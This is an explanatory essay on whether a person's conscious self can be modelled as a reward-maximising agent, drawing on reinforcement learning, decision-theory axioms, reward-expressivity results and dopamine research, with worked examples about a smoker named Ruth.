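# Is the conscious self a reward-maximising agent, and what would its true reward be?

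## What does it mean to model a self as a reward-maximising agent?

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. Both treat an agent as maximising a quantity, called reward in reinforcement learning and utility in decision theory. Neuroscientists use reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, and economists use utility to model what people buy.

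Whether it is right to model a person, and the conscious self in particular, as a reward-maximising agent depends on what "reward", "self" and "maximise" mean, and people who use these words disagree about their meanings. The organisers of UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held in May 2026, listed the interpretation of "reward" among the commitments the field has not examined enough.

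### States, actions and rewards

In the standard model, an agent interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, meaning whatever information bears on what can happen next, and picks an action. The environment then changes to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) pictures the agent as a bird that must choose between a field where it found many worms yesterday and a field it has never tried.

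The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation, action or transition. In a toy problem that Jensen uses, an agent walks across a grid beside a cliff. The reward is −100 for falling off, +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Those three numbers are the entire reward function, and the small penalty for each step makes the shortest safe path the best one.

A single reward is a poor guide to how well the agent is doing, because an unpleasant step may lead somewhere good. What the agent is supposed to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

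G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 one step after that. Jensen offers three interpretations of γ. The agent may care less about distant rewards, there may be a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the situation ends at any given step, so that later rewards may never come, or γ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy. The choice matters a lot in a model of a person, because γ describes her desires on the first interpretation and her circumstances on the second, while on the third it is a convenience for the modeller and need not correspond to anything in her.

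A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. Reward and value can differ. For example, an hour in the dentist's chair brings low reward but may have high value, because it leads to years of painless chewing.

### A mouse, a sound and a piece of cheese

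An agent new to its environment does not know these values and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning does so by comparing one guess with the next. When the agent moves from a state s to a state s′ and receives a reward r, the method computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent has just left, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it has just entered. The method then adds a fraction α of the error δ to V(s).

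De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. Before any learning, both estimates stand at zero, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the whole error goes into the estimate (α = 1), the sound is worth 1 after a single trial. Learning is usually more cautious than that. With α = 0.1, and with nothing of value following the cheese, the numbers run like this:

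| Trial | Value of the sound before | Error δ | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 20 | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.878 |

The error shrinks as the cheese becomes less of a surprise. Suppose the sound has reached its full value of 1. If one day no cheese comes, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of the sound falls. If instead a light starts to come on one step before the sound, the step from light to sound brings no cheese, but with γ = 0.9 the error is at first 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and over many trials the light's value rises to 0.9. In this way value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably precedes it, a pattern that also appears in recordings of dopamine cells.

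Besides estimating values, the agent needs a rule for choosing actions. The simplest is to take the action with the highest estimated return, but occasionally try one at random in case it is better. Learning under such a rule can approach the best possible policy. Jensen notes that for Q-learning, a standard algorithm, this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many visits to every state and action and vanishingly small adjustments. Animals cannot meet these conditions because their lives are finite.

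The arithmetic doesn't require the mouse to have any notion of reward. The number 1 enters a sum that changes a stored estimate, and the number itself is not kept. The changed estimate makes the mouse respond differently to a sound.

### Utility is a different kind of number

Decision theory begins with preferences, and it derives its numbers from them. The central result is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They considered a person who compares lotteries, that is, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and they laid down four conditions on her preferences:

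- Completeness: of any two options, she finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays so when she mixes each of them with the same chance of some further option.

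They proved that her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to derive utilities from preferences. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday destination, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then find the lottery between those two that she likes exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, so a scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 represents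 the same preferences.

One difference between reward and utility is that reward occurs in the agent at a particular moment, when the agent can learn from it. Utility is a ranking of outcomes, not something received at a particular time, and it can cover outcomes the agent will never observe. For example, a mother can rank futures by how her children fare after her death.

Adding 2 to every utility changes no preference, but adding 2 to every reward can change which behaviour is best, because the agent's actions determine how many rewards it collects. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 at each step until it gets out, with no discounting. It does best to leave quickly. If 2 is added to each reward, every step inside brings +1, and the agent does best to stay forever.

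The return is closer to utility because it scores a whole course of events, so a modeller can treat it as the utility of that course. Converting any ranking of lives into a stream of momentary rewards requires the reward hypothesis, the further assumption that one summed number can express every goal.

Philosophers disagree about what a person's utility function represents. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates the question of whether preferences define utility or only reveal it from the question of whether utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, or just a convenient way to write preferences down. Preference is also ambiguous. If it is only choice behaviour, a person's preferences are automatically complete, because she always ends up doing something when she faces two options. If it is a considered judgement, as most philosophers understand it, her preferences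 may be incomplete, because she may have no judgement about some pairs of options.

### Which self?

To model a person this way, we have to say where the agent ends and its environment begins. Textbooks count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if it is inside the skull. Muscles and sense organs are therefore part of the environment. So is the process that computes the reward, because an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. One body may also contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation another faces.

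"Conscious self" can mean the whole person, as a being who is aware of things. The agent is then roughly what we ordinarily call a person, and her actions are things like going to work or lighting a cigarette.

In a narrower sense, the phrase means the part of her that weighs reasons, makes resolutions and can report them. This part encounters a craving as something outside itself, like the weather. Its actions include mental ones, such as turning attention elsewhere.

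The phrase can also refer to the brain's model of itself, the representation that gives a person the sense of being a single someone in charge. The brain may use this representation when choosing, but the representation itself makes no choices, so it makes little sense to ask whether it maximises reward. One can ask instead whether the brain represents the person as pursuing reward, and whether that representation is accurate.

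### Three claims in one sentence

Even once the self is defined, "the self maximises reward" can mean three different things. It can mean that the person behaves as some reward function would recommend, that past rewards shaped her habits, or that she represents reward and acts in order to get it. People shift between these meanings, partly because "maximise" suits all of them.

The learning claim fits someone like Ruth well, who has smoked for twenty years and wants to stop. Nicotine took effect within seconds each time she smoked after her morning coffee. If that effect acts as a reward signal, the temporal-difference rule raises the value of lighting up whenever there is coffee on the table. Ruth need not have ever thought about reward for this to happen, and she now reaches for the packet automatically while she is on the telephone.

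So the pursuit claim does not follow. Turner (2022) argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led him to eat, mostly about his friends, the nearby shop and the slice in front of him. Reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if he was already having them. Turner also proposes a test. A "reward optimizer", in his sense, reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Ruth would have to choose between a cigarette whose effect on her brain is blocked and a device that produces that effect without a cigarette. If she always chooses the device, she smokes for the reward signal.

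The test would show which way Ruth's choices lean, but not what she has in mind, because on Turner's definition an agent can be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward. Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This suggests that people are somewhat drawn to experience for its own sake, though he doubts that pleasure and the brain's prediction error are the same thing. In 2023 he also restricted his argument to a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly from the rewards received, without simulating consequences, whereas Ruth can foresee the consequences of a cigarette. For people, then, his essay offers only a plausible mechanism and an analogy, but it does show that the step from "reward trained her" to "she is after reward" needs a separate argument.

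The descriptive claim also has trouble explaining foreseeable reversals of preference. Ruth throws away a full packet of cigarettes on Sunday night and buys another on Monday morning. Suppose smoking on Monday is worth 4 to her that day, abstaining is worth 5 on Tuesday, and γ is 0.9 per day. On Monday, abstaining wins by 4.5 to 4. Viewed from Sunday, both values are multiplied by another 0.9, so abstaining wins by 4.05 to 3.6, which is the same ratio. If the rewards are changed so that smoking wins on Monday, it also wins on Sunday, and she has no reason to throw the packet away. No pair of fixed rewards with a constant discount factor can therefore explain both actions, provided that on Sunday Ruth foresees Monday's choice.

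A modeller can still describe Ruth as maximising reward by supposing that on Sunday she fails to foresee how strong the craving will be, or that throwing out cigarettes carries its own reward. But with enough freedom to add such assumptions, the description becomes worthless, because a function that assigns 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else would fit any life. Even a simple function that fit her choices would not settle what her psychology is. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* allows that the utilities and probabilities derived from someone's preferences may be quite disconnected from her actual desires and beliefs, although it also holds that inference to the best explanation favours taking them at face value. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and deny that the representation theorems used to derive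 utilities from preferences can show what utilities are.

Suppose a doctor shows Ruth a scan and she never smokes again. A reward function that heavily penalises lung disease describes her behaviour from then on, yet no reward has trained her to refuse a cigarette. De Font-Reaulx gives a smaller example, in which he wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" on the label and wants it less. A defender of the learning claim can answer that earlier rewards taught Ruth to trust doctors. That may be true, but it makes the claim much looser than the one about coffee.

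Pursuit can also occur without the others. If Ruth had read that a nicotine spray gives a faster hit, and bought one for the sensation before ever trying it, she would have been pursuing a reward that had never reinforced the purchase. She might also have chosen a weak brand and got little of the sensation she was pursuing.

In the textbook model, the agent learns from the same number it aims to maximise. De Font-Reaulx's "puzzle of reward" is that nothing in people seems fit for both roles, since a learning signal should be simple and innate, while an aim should be something a person could care about for its own sake. The signal that trained Ruth to smoke in the morning could fill the first role, but whatever she wanted on Sunday night seems to be something else. Anyone who asks what her true reward is has to say which of the two they mean.

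## Can one reward number capture everything a person aims at?

Suppose "true reward" means what Ruth is aiming at, rather than the signal that trained her to smoke. She wants to give up cigarettes, see her friends, keep her job and be fair to her sister. To describe all these aims with a reward function, a modeller has to put them on one scale, by giving each moment a number and adding the numbers up.

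Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, claimed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes, for people as well as machines, "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. This claim is called the reward hypothesis.

### One number, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, make the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, all serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises only satiation still has to tell good nuts from bad, remember where it hid them and bluff so that rivals don't steal them. They think the choice of reward may matter surprisingly little. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help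 and eventually build a company.

*Reward is enough* concerns the abilities that develop when an agent pursues one reward, whereas the reward hypothesis concerns the goals that a reward can express. Even if Ruth learned to talk because talking brought her reward, one number might still not capture all her adult aims.

The best example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a program that received no reward until the end of each game of Go, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to weigh local fights against the whole board. But Go has an agreed way of winning, which a human life lacks.

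TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the thesis as almost meaninglessly vague, since its support consists of repeating that known solutions are consistent with it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces it to the self-interested "economic man" of economics and to radical behaviourism, which explains conduct by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished reinforcement learning from behaviourism, writing that it lets an agent build up and use internal states.

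Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward number is inadequate. Silver and colleagues had suggested that one reward can represent several objectives as a weighted combination, but some sensible compromises won't be selected whatever the weights. Say Ruth can spend her week in one of three ways. The first scores 10 for work and 0 for friends, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. If work has weight w and friends 1 − w, the first two weeks score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The third week always scores 4, so no weights select it, although plenty of people would choose it.

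Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that any rule for trading off several rewards ranks policies the same way as some single reward function only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution may optimise only reproductive success, but the animals it produces have separate drives for food, water, company and sex. They point out that an animal must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours or days, and conclude that no single signal could combine the two. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a reward function can penalise pain heavily from the start and hunger only lightly until the animal has missed several meals.

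The two sides also disagree about which theory is more general. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising a single reward, while Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry. This exchange settles little, because the answer depends on whether one number can replace the list.

One reward number can capture everything Ruth aims at if the modeller scores each week as a whole and gives the balanced week the highest number. Adding up separate points for work and friendship fails. The question is then which rankings of whole weeks, or whole lives, a modeller can break down into a sum of rewards for single steps.

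### When a life adds up

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), every history has a utility.

We can then define rewards without any further assumption. The reward for a step is how much it changes the utility of the history so far. If a day's utility is 0 in the morning, 3 after breakfast with a friend, 2 after a quarrel and 7 after the two make up, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which sum to the final utility of 7.

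But making up earns 5 only because there was a quarrel. In general, an agent would have to remember its entire past to work out such rewards, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to. The textbook model uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step. To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference.

Let t be a single step, and let tA be the history in which t comes first and A follows. For every t there must be a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries whatever A and B are:

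- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

If we write out the expected utilities, set them equal and multiply through by 1 + γ(t), we get:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same step before two histories may shrink the gap between them, but it can't reverse their order. When γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss between the two histories, with step t added before one of them, and the agent must not care which history is delayed.

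Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, where expected utility reproduces the preferences. Half of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and the earlier equation becomes u(tA) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so u(t) is the reward. The preferences fix the rewards except for the unit of measurement. The discount can vary from one step to another, which makes the result more general than the model with a constant γ.

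The theorem describes what preferences would have to be like, and gives no reason to think that anyone's brain contains such a signal. Bowling and colleagues present it as neither confirming nor refuting Sutton's claim. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to fit the five axioms, and so should check whether the goal actually fits them. They call the reward hypothesis a dogma because researchers so often presuppose it, although they concede that it was only meant as a hypothesis.

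### Fish or curry

Ordinary preferences can break the fifth axiom. Ruth likes fish and curry equally but doesn't want the same dish twice in a day, so she prefers curry for dinner if she had fish for lunch, and fish if she had curry. Her lunch reverses her preference between the two dinners, which the axiom forbids.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found a task with this structure. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to do something and can influence him only by choosing his reward function. Alice may have three kinds of task in mind:

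- a set of acceptable policies, every other policy being unacceptable
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, that is, of particular courses of events of a fixed length

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their small example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Ruth's menu is the same task, with meals as states and dishes as actions. At lunch, fish earns reward a and curry earns b. At dinner, fish earns c and curry earns d, with any discount already applied to all four rewards.

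| Lunch | Dinner | Total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Fish | a + c | No |
| Curry | Curry | b + d | No |
| Fish | Curry | a + d | Yes |
| Curry | Fish | b + c | Yes |

The totals for the two acceptable, varied days add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable, repetitive days. If each varied day had a higher total than each repetitive day, the varied days would have the larger sum, which is impossible. The same problem arises when Alice wants Bob to walk across a grid in any direction he likes, as long as he never changes direction.

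To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small worlds, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to hand-picked examples. But random sets of policies don't represent what people want, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail to express human goals.

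A reward can't express some other aims because they concern things that never happen. In a second example from the same paper, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Ruth might care that she would have stood by a friend who never needed her. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start by ranking policies only by the histories that result. Skalse and Abate discuss a related type of aim, which they call modal tasks, such as always being *able* to return to the starting point. Someone happy in her marriage may still want to be free to leave it. Skalse and Abate prove that ordinary rewards typically can't express such aims.

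### The price of a longer memory

The menu problem is easy to fix by including what Ruth had for lunch in the state at dinner. There are then three states (lunch, dinner after fish, dinner after curry), and a dinner that differs from lunch gets a reward of 1. Both varied days now score 1 and both repetitive days score 0.

Computer scientists have made this repair systematic. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that converts a decision problem whose rewards depend on the past, expressed in a suitable form, into an equivalent problem with Markov rewards. A "reward machine" is a reward function with a small device that tracks the relevant past. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies that reward machines can produce but plain Markov rewards can't.

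Including the past in the state takes more memory. If Ruth's wishes depended on the full record of her last ten meals, with two possible dishes each time, she would need to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 records. If the state included her whole past, no state would ever occur twice. She could then learn nothing from the temporal-difference rule, at least in its simple form, which keeps a separate value for each state and improves it over repeated visits. Abel and colleagues give the rapid growth in the number of histories as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

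How much Ruth has to remember depends on her aim. To return favours, she only has to remember whom she owes. If she wants her life as a whole to make sense as a story, it is much harder to say what she could safely forget.

A modeller can also keep the simple state and replace the single reward number with several. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can pick it out. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

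A richer state has another drawback, which matters more for the question about the self. The more of the past a modeller may include in the state, the fewer patterns of behaviour a reward function could fail to fit.

### A reward for whatever she does

In the extreme case, the reward function gives Ruth 1 for each thing she actually does and less for anything else. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, she collects the maximum possible total, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, by behaving exactly as she does. The same method makes her brother a reward maximiser, though he does everything differently, and also a stone, if we give it 1 for every second it lies still.

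Skalse and Abate state that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some Markov reward. This is compatible with the menu result, because "fish at lunch, curry at dinner" is a single policy, and some reward makes it the best one. No reward could express Ruth's approval of both varied days together with her rejection of both repetitive ones. Someone who only watches her eat sees one policy at a time and can always fit a reward to it, so a good fit is no evidence about her self.

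Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they reply that their claim is stronger, because they hold that abilities emerge from simple rewards that nobody designed to produce those abilities. The reply is fair, but it answers the charge of vagueness only if someone names the simple reward before looking at the behaviour.

A more demanding test is to fix the reward function in one setting and see whether it still works in another. A model can fail this test, because Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments but not by the same function in all of them. If one short function predicted Ruth's behaviour at home and still predicted it after she changed jobs and moved abroad, we would have learned something about her, even though other reward functions might fit the same behaviour.

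### Do people meet the conditions?

Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many ways people depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues respond that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. For example, a chess player who blunders away her queen still wants to win.

This defence supports a claim about what people aim at. It doesn't help a model meant to describe their choices, because such a model is wrong whenever it predicts the wrong choice, even if that choice was a blunder. The defence also needs a way to recognise a blunder other than that it breaks an axiom. Otherwise, no choice could count against the axioms. One reasonable test is whether the person would take the choice back once she understood the conflict. If she would still stand by it, the description of her aims is wrong.

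**Completeness.** In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that resist comparison, such as happiness and justice. Chang observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. The completeness axiom allows for indifference, but someone who can't rank two options isn't necessarily indifferent between them. A small bonus can test this. Suppose a woman can't choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a teacher, and the school then offers her £500 a year more to teach. The money would settle the choice if she had been indifferent, so if she is still stuck, she wasn't indifferent, and no pair of numbers represents her attitude.

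She may be unable to rank the two jobs because she doesn't know how much she would like each. That explanation is less convincing for another pair in *Three Dogmas*, a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, since most people know both well. She also isn't making any obvious error that she could correct. So if someone still can't rank the options after careful thought, their incomplete preferences count against describing them with a single reward number. A modeller could still represent her with several utility functions and call one option better only when all of them rank it higher.

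**Transitivity.** Suppose a man chooses the job with the shorter commute unless the pay differs by more than £1,000, in which case he chooses the job that pays more. Job A pays £30,000 with a 20-minute commute, job B £30,800 with 30 minutes, and job C £31,600 with 40 minutes. He prefers A to B and B to C for the shorter commute, but C to A for the money. If he pays £10 each time he swaps to a job he prefers, he can go from C to B to A and back to C, ending up in the same job but £30 poorer. Most of us would call this a mistake, and it's hard to imagine him defending it.

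**Continuity.** Some people would say that no amount of money could justify any risk to their child's life. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent such a strict priority. In 1953 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out a version of the theory without continuity, using lists of numbers instead of single ones. But a parent who drives her child across town to buy cheaper shoes has accepted a small risk for a small saving. If she held the strict priority, money could affect her choice only between options that were exactly equal in safety, which almost never happens. If she also says that no amount of money could justify any risk, she is more likely to be wrong about that than to have made a mistake by driving.

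**Independence.** The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In its usual form, someone chooses between A and B and then between C and D, where one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize, in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B and then D over C. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing A implies that 0.11 × u(1) is greater than 0.10 × u(5), and choosing D implies that it is smaller, so no utility function allows both choices.

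Expected utility does allow plain caution. Skalse and Abate mention someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which is consistent with expected utility as long as 11 is worth less than twice as much to her as 5. They argue that a Markov reward can't express such caution about a total that builds up over many steps, because the value of the next gain would depend on how much she already had. The state would have to include the running total, which is the memory problem again.

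Some people who choose A and D change their minds when they see the table, so by their own standards they had made a mistake. Others keep their choices. One of them might explain that drawing ticket 1 after choosing B would be unbearable, because she would have thrown away a certain million. The 0 in B and the 0 in D are then different outcomes for her, and once the modeller counts the regret as part of the outcome, she no longer violates independence. Counting regret this way is legitimate if she avoids regret in other choices too. But if the modeller adds a new feeling every time the axiom fails, we are back to a reward that can be fitted to whatever she does.

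**Time.** Psychologists often model impatience with hyperbolic discounting, according to which an amount A after a delay D has the present value

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 a day, the order of two payments depends on how far away they are:

| Payments on offer | Value of 50 | Value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 after 1 day, 100 after 5 days | 25 | 16.7 |
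| 50 after 11 days, 100 after 15 days | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the 100 but ten days later takes the 50. A constant γ can't account for this switch, or for Ruth throwing her cigarettes away on Sunday and buying more on Monday.

Bowling and colleagues allow the discount to vary from step to step, but they expressly leave hyperbolic discounting aside. If each step has a date, daily discount factors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on reproduce all her preferences today. Under those factors, the four days between the payments reduce the 100 only to 75, as valued on the day of the 50, so she should still wait when that day comes. In fact she doesn't wait, because the steep factors always start from the current day. Each day's preferences have their own reward function, but none of these functions fits her preferences on every day.

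Bowling and colleagues describe a similar switch, between $100 after 100 days and $110 after 101, when discussing a further condition, sequential consistency. Under this condition, a person's preference about what to do if a situation arises should not change merely because the situation does arise. They find this condition much harder to reject than independence, but acknowledge that people often violate it.

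The standard for mistakes is difficult to apply here because her preferences on one day conflict with her preferences on another. On each day alone, her preferences are clear and she has nothing to take back. If she regularly regrets taking the 50 and tries to arrange beforehand that she can't, that is a good reason to treat the 100 as her aim and the 50 as a lapse. Ruth's Sunday nights with the packet look like this. But a person who takes the 50 without regret, and makes the same plan again next month, is not failing by any standard of her own. A single Markov reward with a constant discount does not describe what she wants, though one might see her as a series of selves who bargain with one another.

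## Do people learn and choose as reward maximisers would?

A person whose preferences conflict from one day to the next may still learn as the temporal-difference rule describes. The axioms concern what Ruth wants, while the rule concerns how past rewards change what she does. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested this learning claim by giving people and animals small rewards and recording what they do next or how their brain cells respond. Some of these experiments also provide evidence about the descriptive claim that people behave as some reward function would recommend, and a few about the pursuit claim that people represent reward and act to get it.

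### Dopamine and unexpected juice

The most influential evidence comes from a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague on dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys learning that a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes the findings. Before training, the cells kept firing at their usual rate when the light came on and fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, they fired faster at the light instead of at the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dropped.

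These results match the error δ in the example of the mouse and the cheese, which moves from the reward to the signal before it and turns negative if the reward doesn't come. Computer scientists had already used the method in 1992 to train a program to play backgammon, and nobody had designed the formula to fit dopamine cells. The match is therefore more impressive than if someone had adjusted the formula after seeing the data.

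This supports the learning claim, because it identifies a signal in the brain that could play the role of δ. It doesn't support the pursuit claim. In a fully predictable routine, the errors shrink to zero, but a thirsty monkey still wants its juice, so it can't simply be pursuing this signal.

Evidence from people is less direct. Qasim, Panov and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory*, recorded electrical activity inside the brains of neurosurgical patients while they gambled for money. Each payout came with a new image, and the patients later took a recognition test on the images. The larger the positive prediction error, the better they remembered the image. This would extend the learning claim from habits to memories of single events, although the researchers calculated the errors from a model and didn't observe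 dopamine cells.

### Cells that respond to other things

The early experiments used well-trained animals doing simple tasks. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings from mice finding their way through a virtual maze. Some dopamine cells responded to things the mice saw, others to movement or to the demands of the task. Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected the usual model to explain everything.

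He and his colleagues have since revised the model. Each cell now receives only part of the information about the world and computes an error from that part, and the cells together produce the full error. This is anatomically plausible, since no single cell has inputs from the whole brain. Joshua Dudman, who favours a different theory, objects that the revised model matches the general pattern of the recordings but not the actual quantities.

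Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues want to replace the prediction-error theory of dopamine. They proposed in 2022 that dopamine marks an event as meaningful, which prompts the animal to look back for its cause. If an animal repeatedly gets sugar it could not have expected, the classic model predicts that its dopamine response will shrink, while theirs predicts that it will grow. The response grew, and they report that their model did better in all 11 of their experiments. Joe Paton's group ran the same tests and found that other versions of the prediction-error model could explain most of the data, but they had not published this when they described it to The Transmitter.

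Namboodiri accepts that he may have refuted only one version of the theory, but he replies that an animal can't use a different algorithm for each paper. He is right to object, because a theory that gets a new version for each experiment can fit any result, just as a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever Ruth does can fit any behaviour.

Other findings are harder to classify. Erin Calipari and colleagues found that mice release dopamine in response to foot shocks as well as good things, and most of all in response to novel things. Another group found dopamine cells that respond to threats rather than rewards and seem to help mice learn to avoid those threats. The same kind of learning rule could apply to a quantity other than reward, so the second finding is not a serious problem for the learning claim.

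In the songbirds Jesse Goldberg studies, dopamine signals errors in a young male's singing while he learns his song. When a potential mate answers an adult male, his dopamine cells stop responding to water or to his own song and respond to her call instead. If dopamine trains the bird, what counts as reward depends on who he is with. A modeller can include the female in the state, as we did with Ruth's lunch, but would have to know in advance that she mattered.

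The critics doubt that all dopamine cells broadcast one number, and that this number is always an error in predicting reward. None of them disputes the 1997 recordings.

### Habit and planning in the same task

Even if the prediction-error theory is right, it explains how values change, not how people use them to choose. Ruth may reach for a cigarette because smoking after coffee has acquired a high stored value, which is called model-free choice. Or she may imagine the next hour with and without a cigarette and choose the one that seems better, which is called model-based choice.

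In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced a "two-step task" to tell them apart. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a simple version for animals, in which the animal chooses between two actions that can each lead to either of two places. For example, a left lever might lead to a red room with probability 0.8 and to a blue room with probability 0.2, while a right lever does the reverse. Each room gives a reward with some probability, and that probability changes without warning. In the version for people, they make a second choice after the first.

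Suppose a player pulls the left lever, which doesn't usually lead to the blue room, but she ends up there and gets a reward of 1. Before this, she valued both levers and both rooms at 0.5, and her learning rate is 0.2.

A model-free learner raises the value of the left lever, which she pulled, to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The right lever stays at 0.5, so she pulls left again. A model-based learner instead raises the value of the blue room to 0.6, then values each lever by how often it leads to each room. The left lever is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 and the right lever is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, so she switches to the right lever.

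| What happened after the left lever | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Red room (usual), reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Red room (usual), no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Blue room (unusual), reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Blue room (unusual), no reward | Switches | Repeats |

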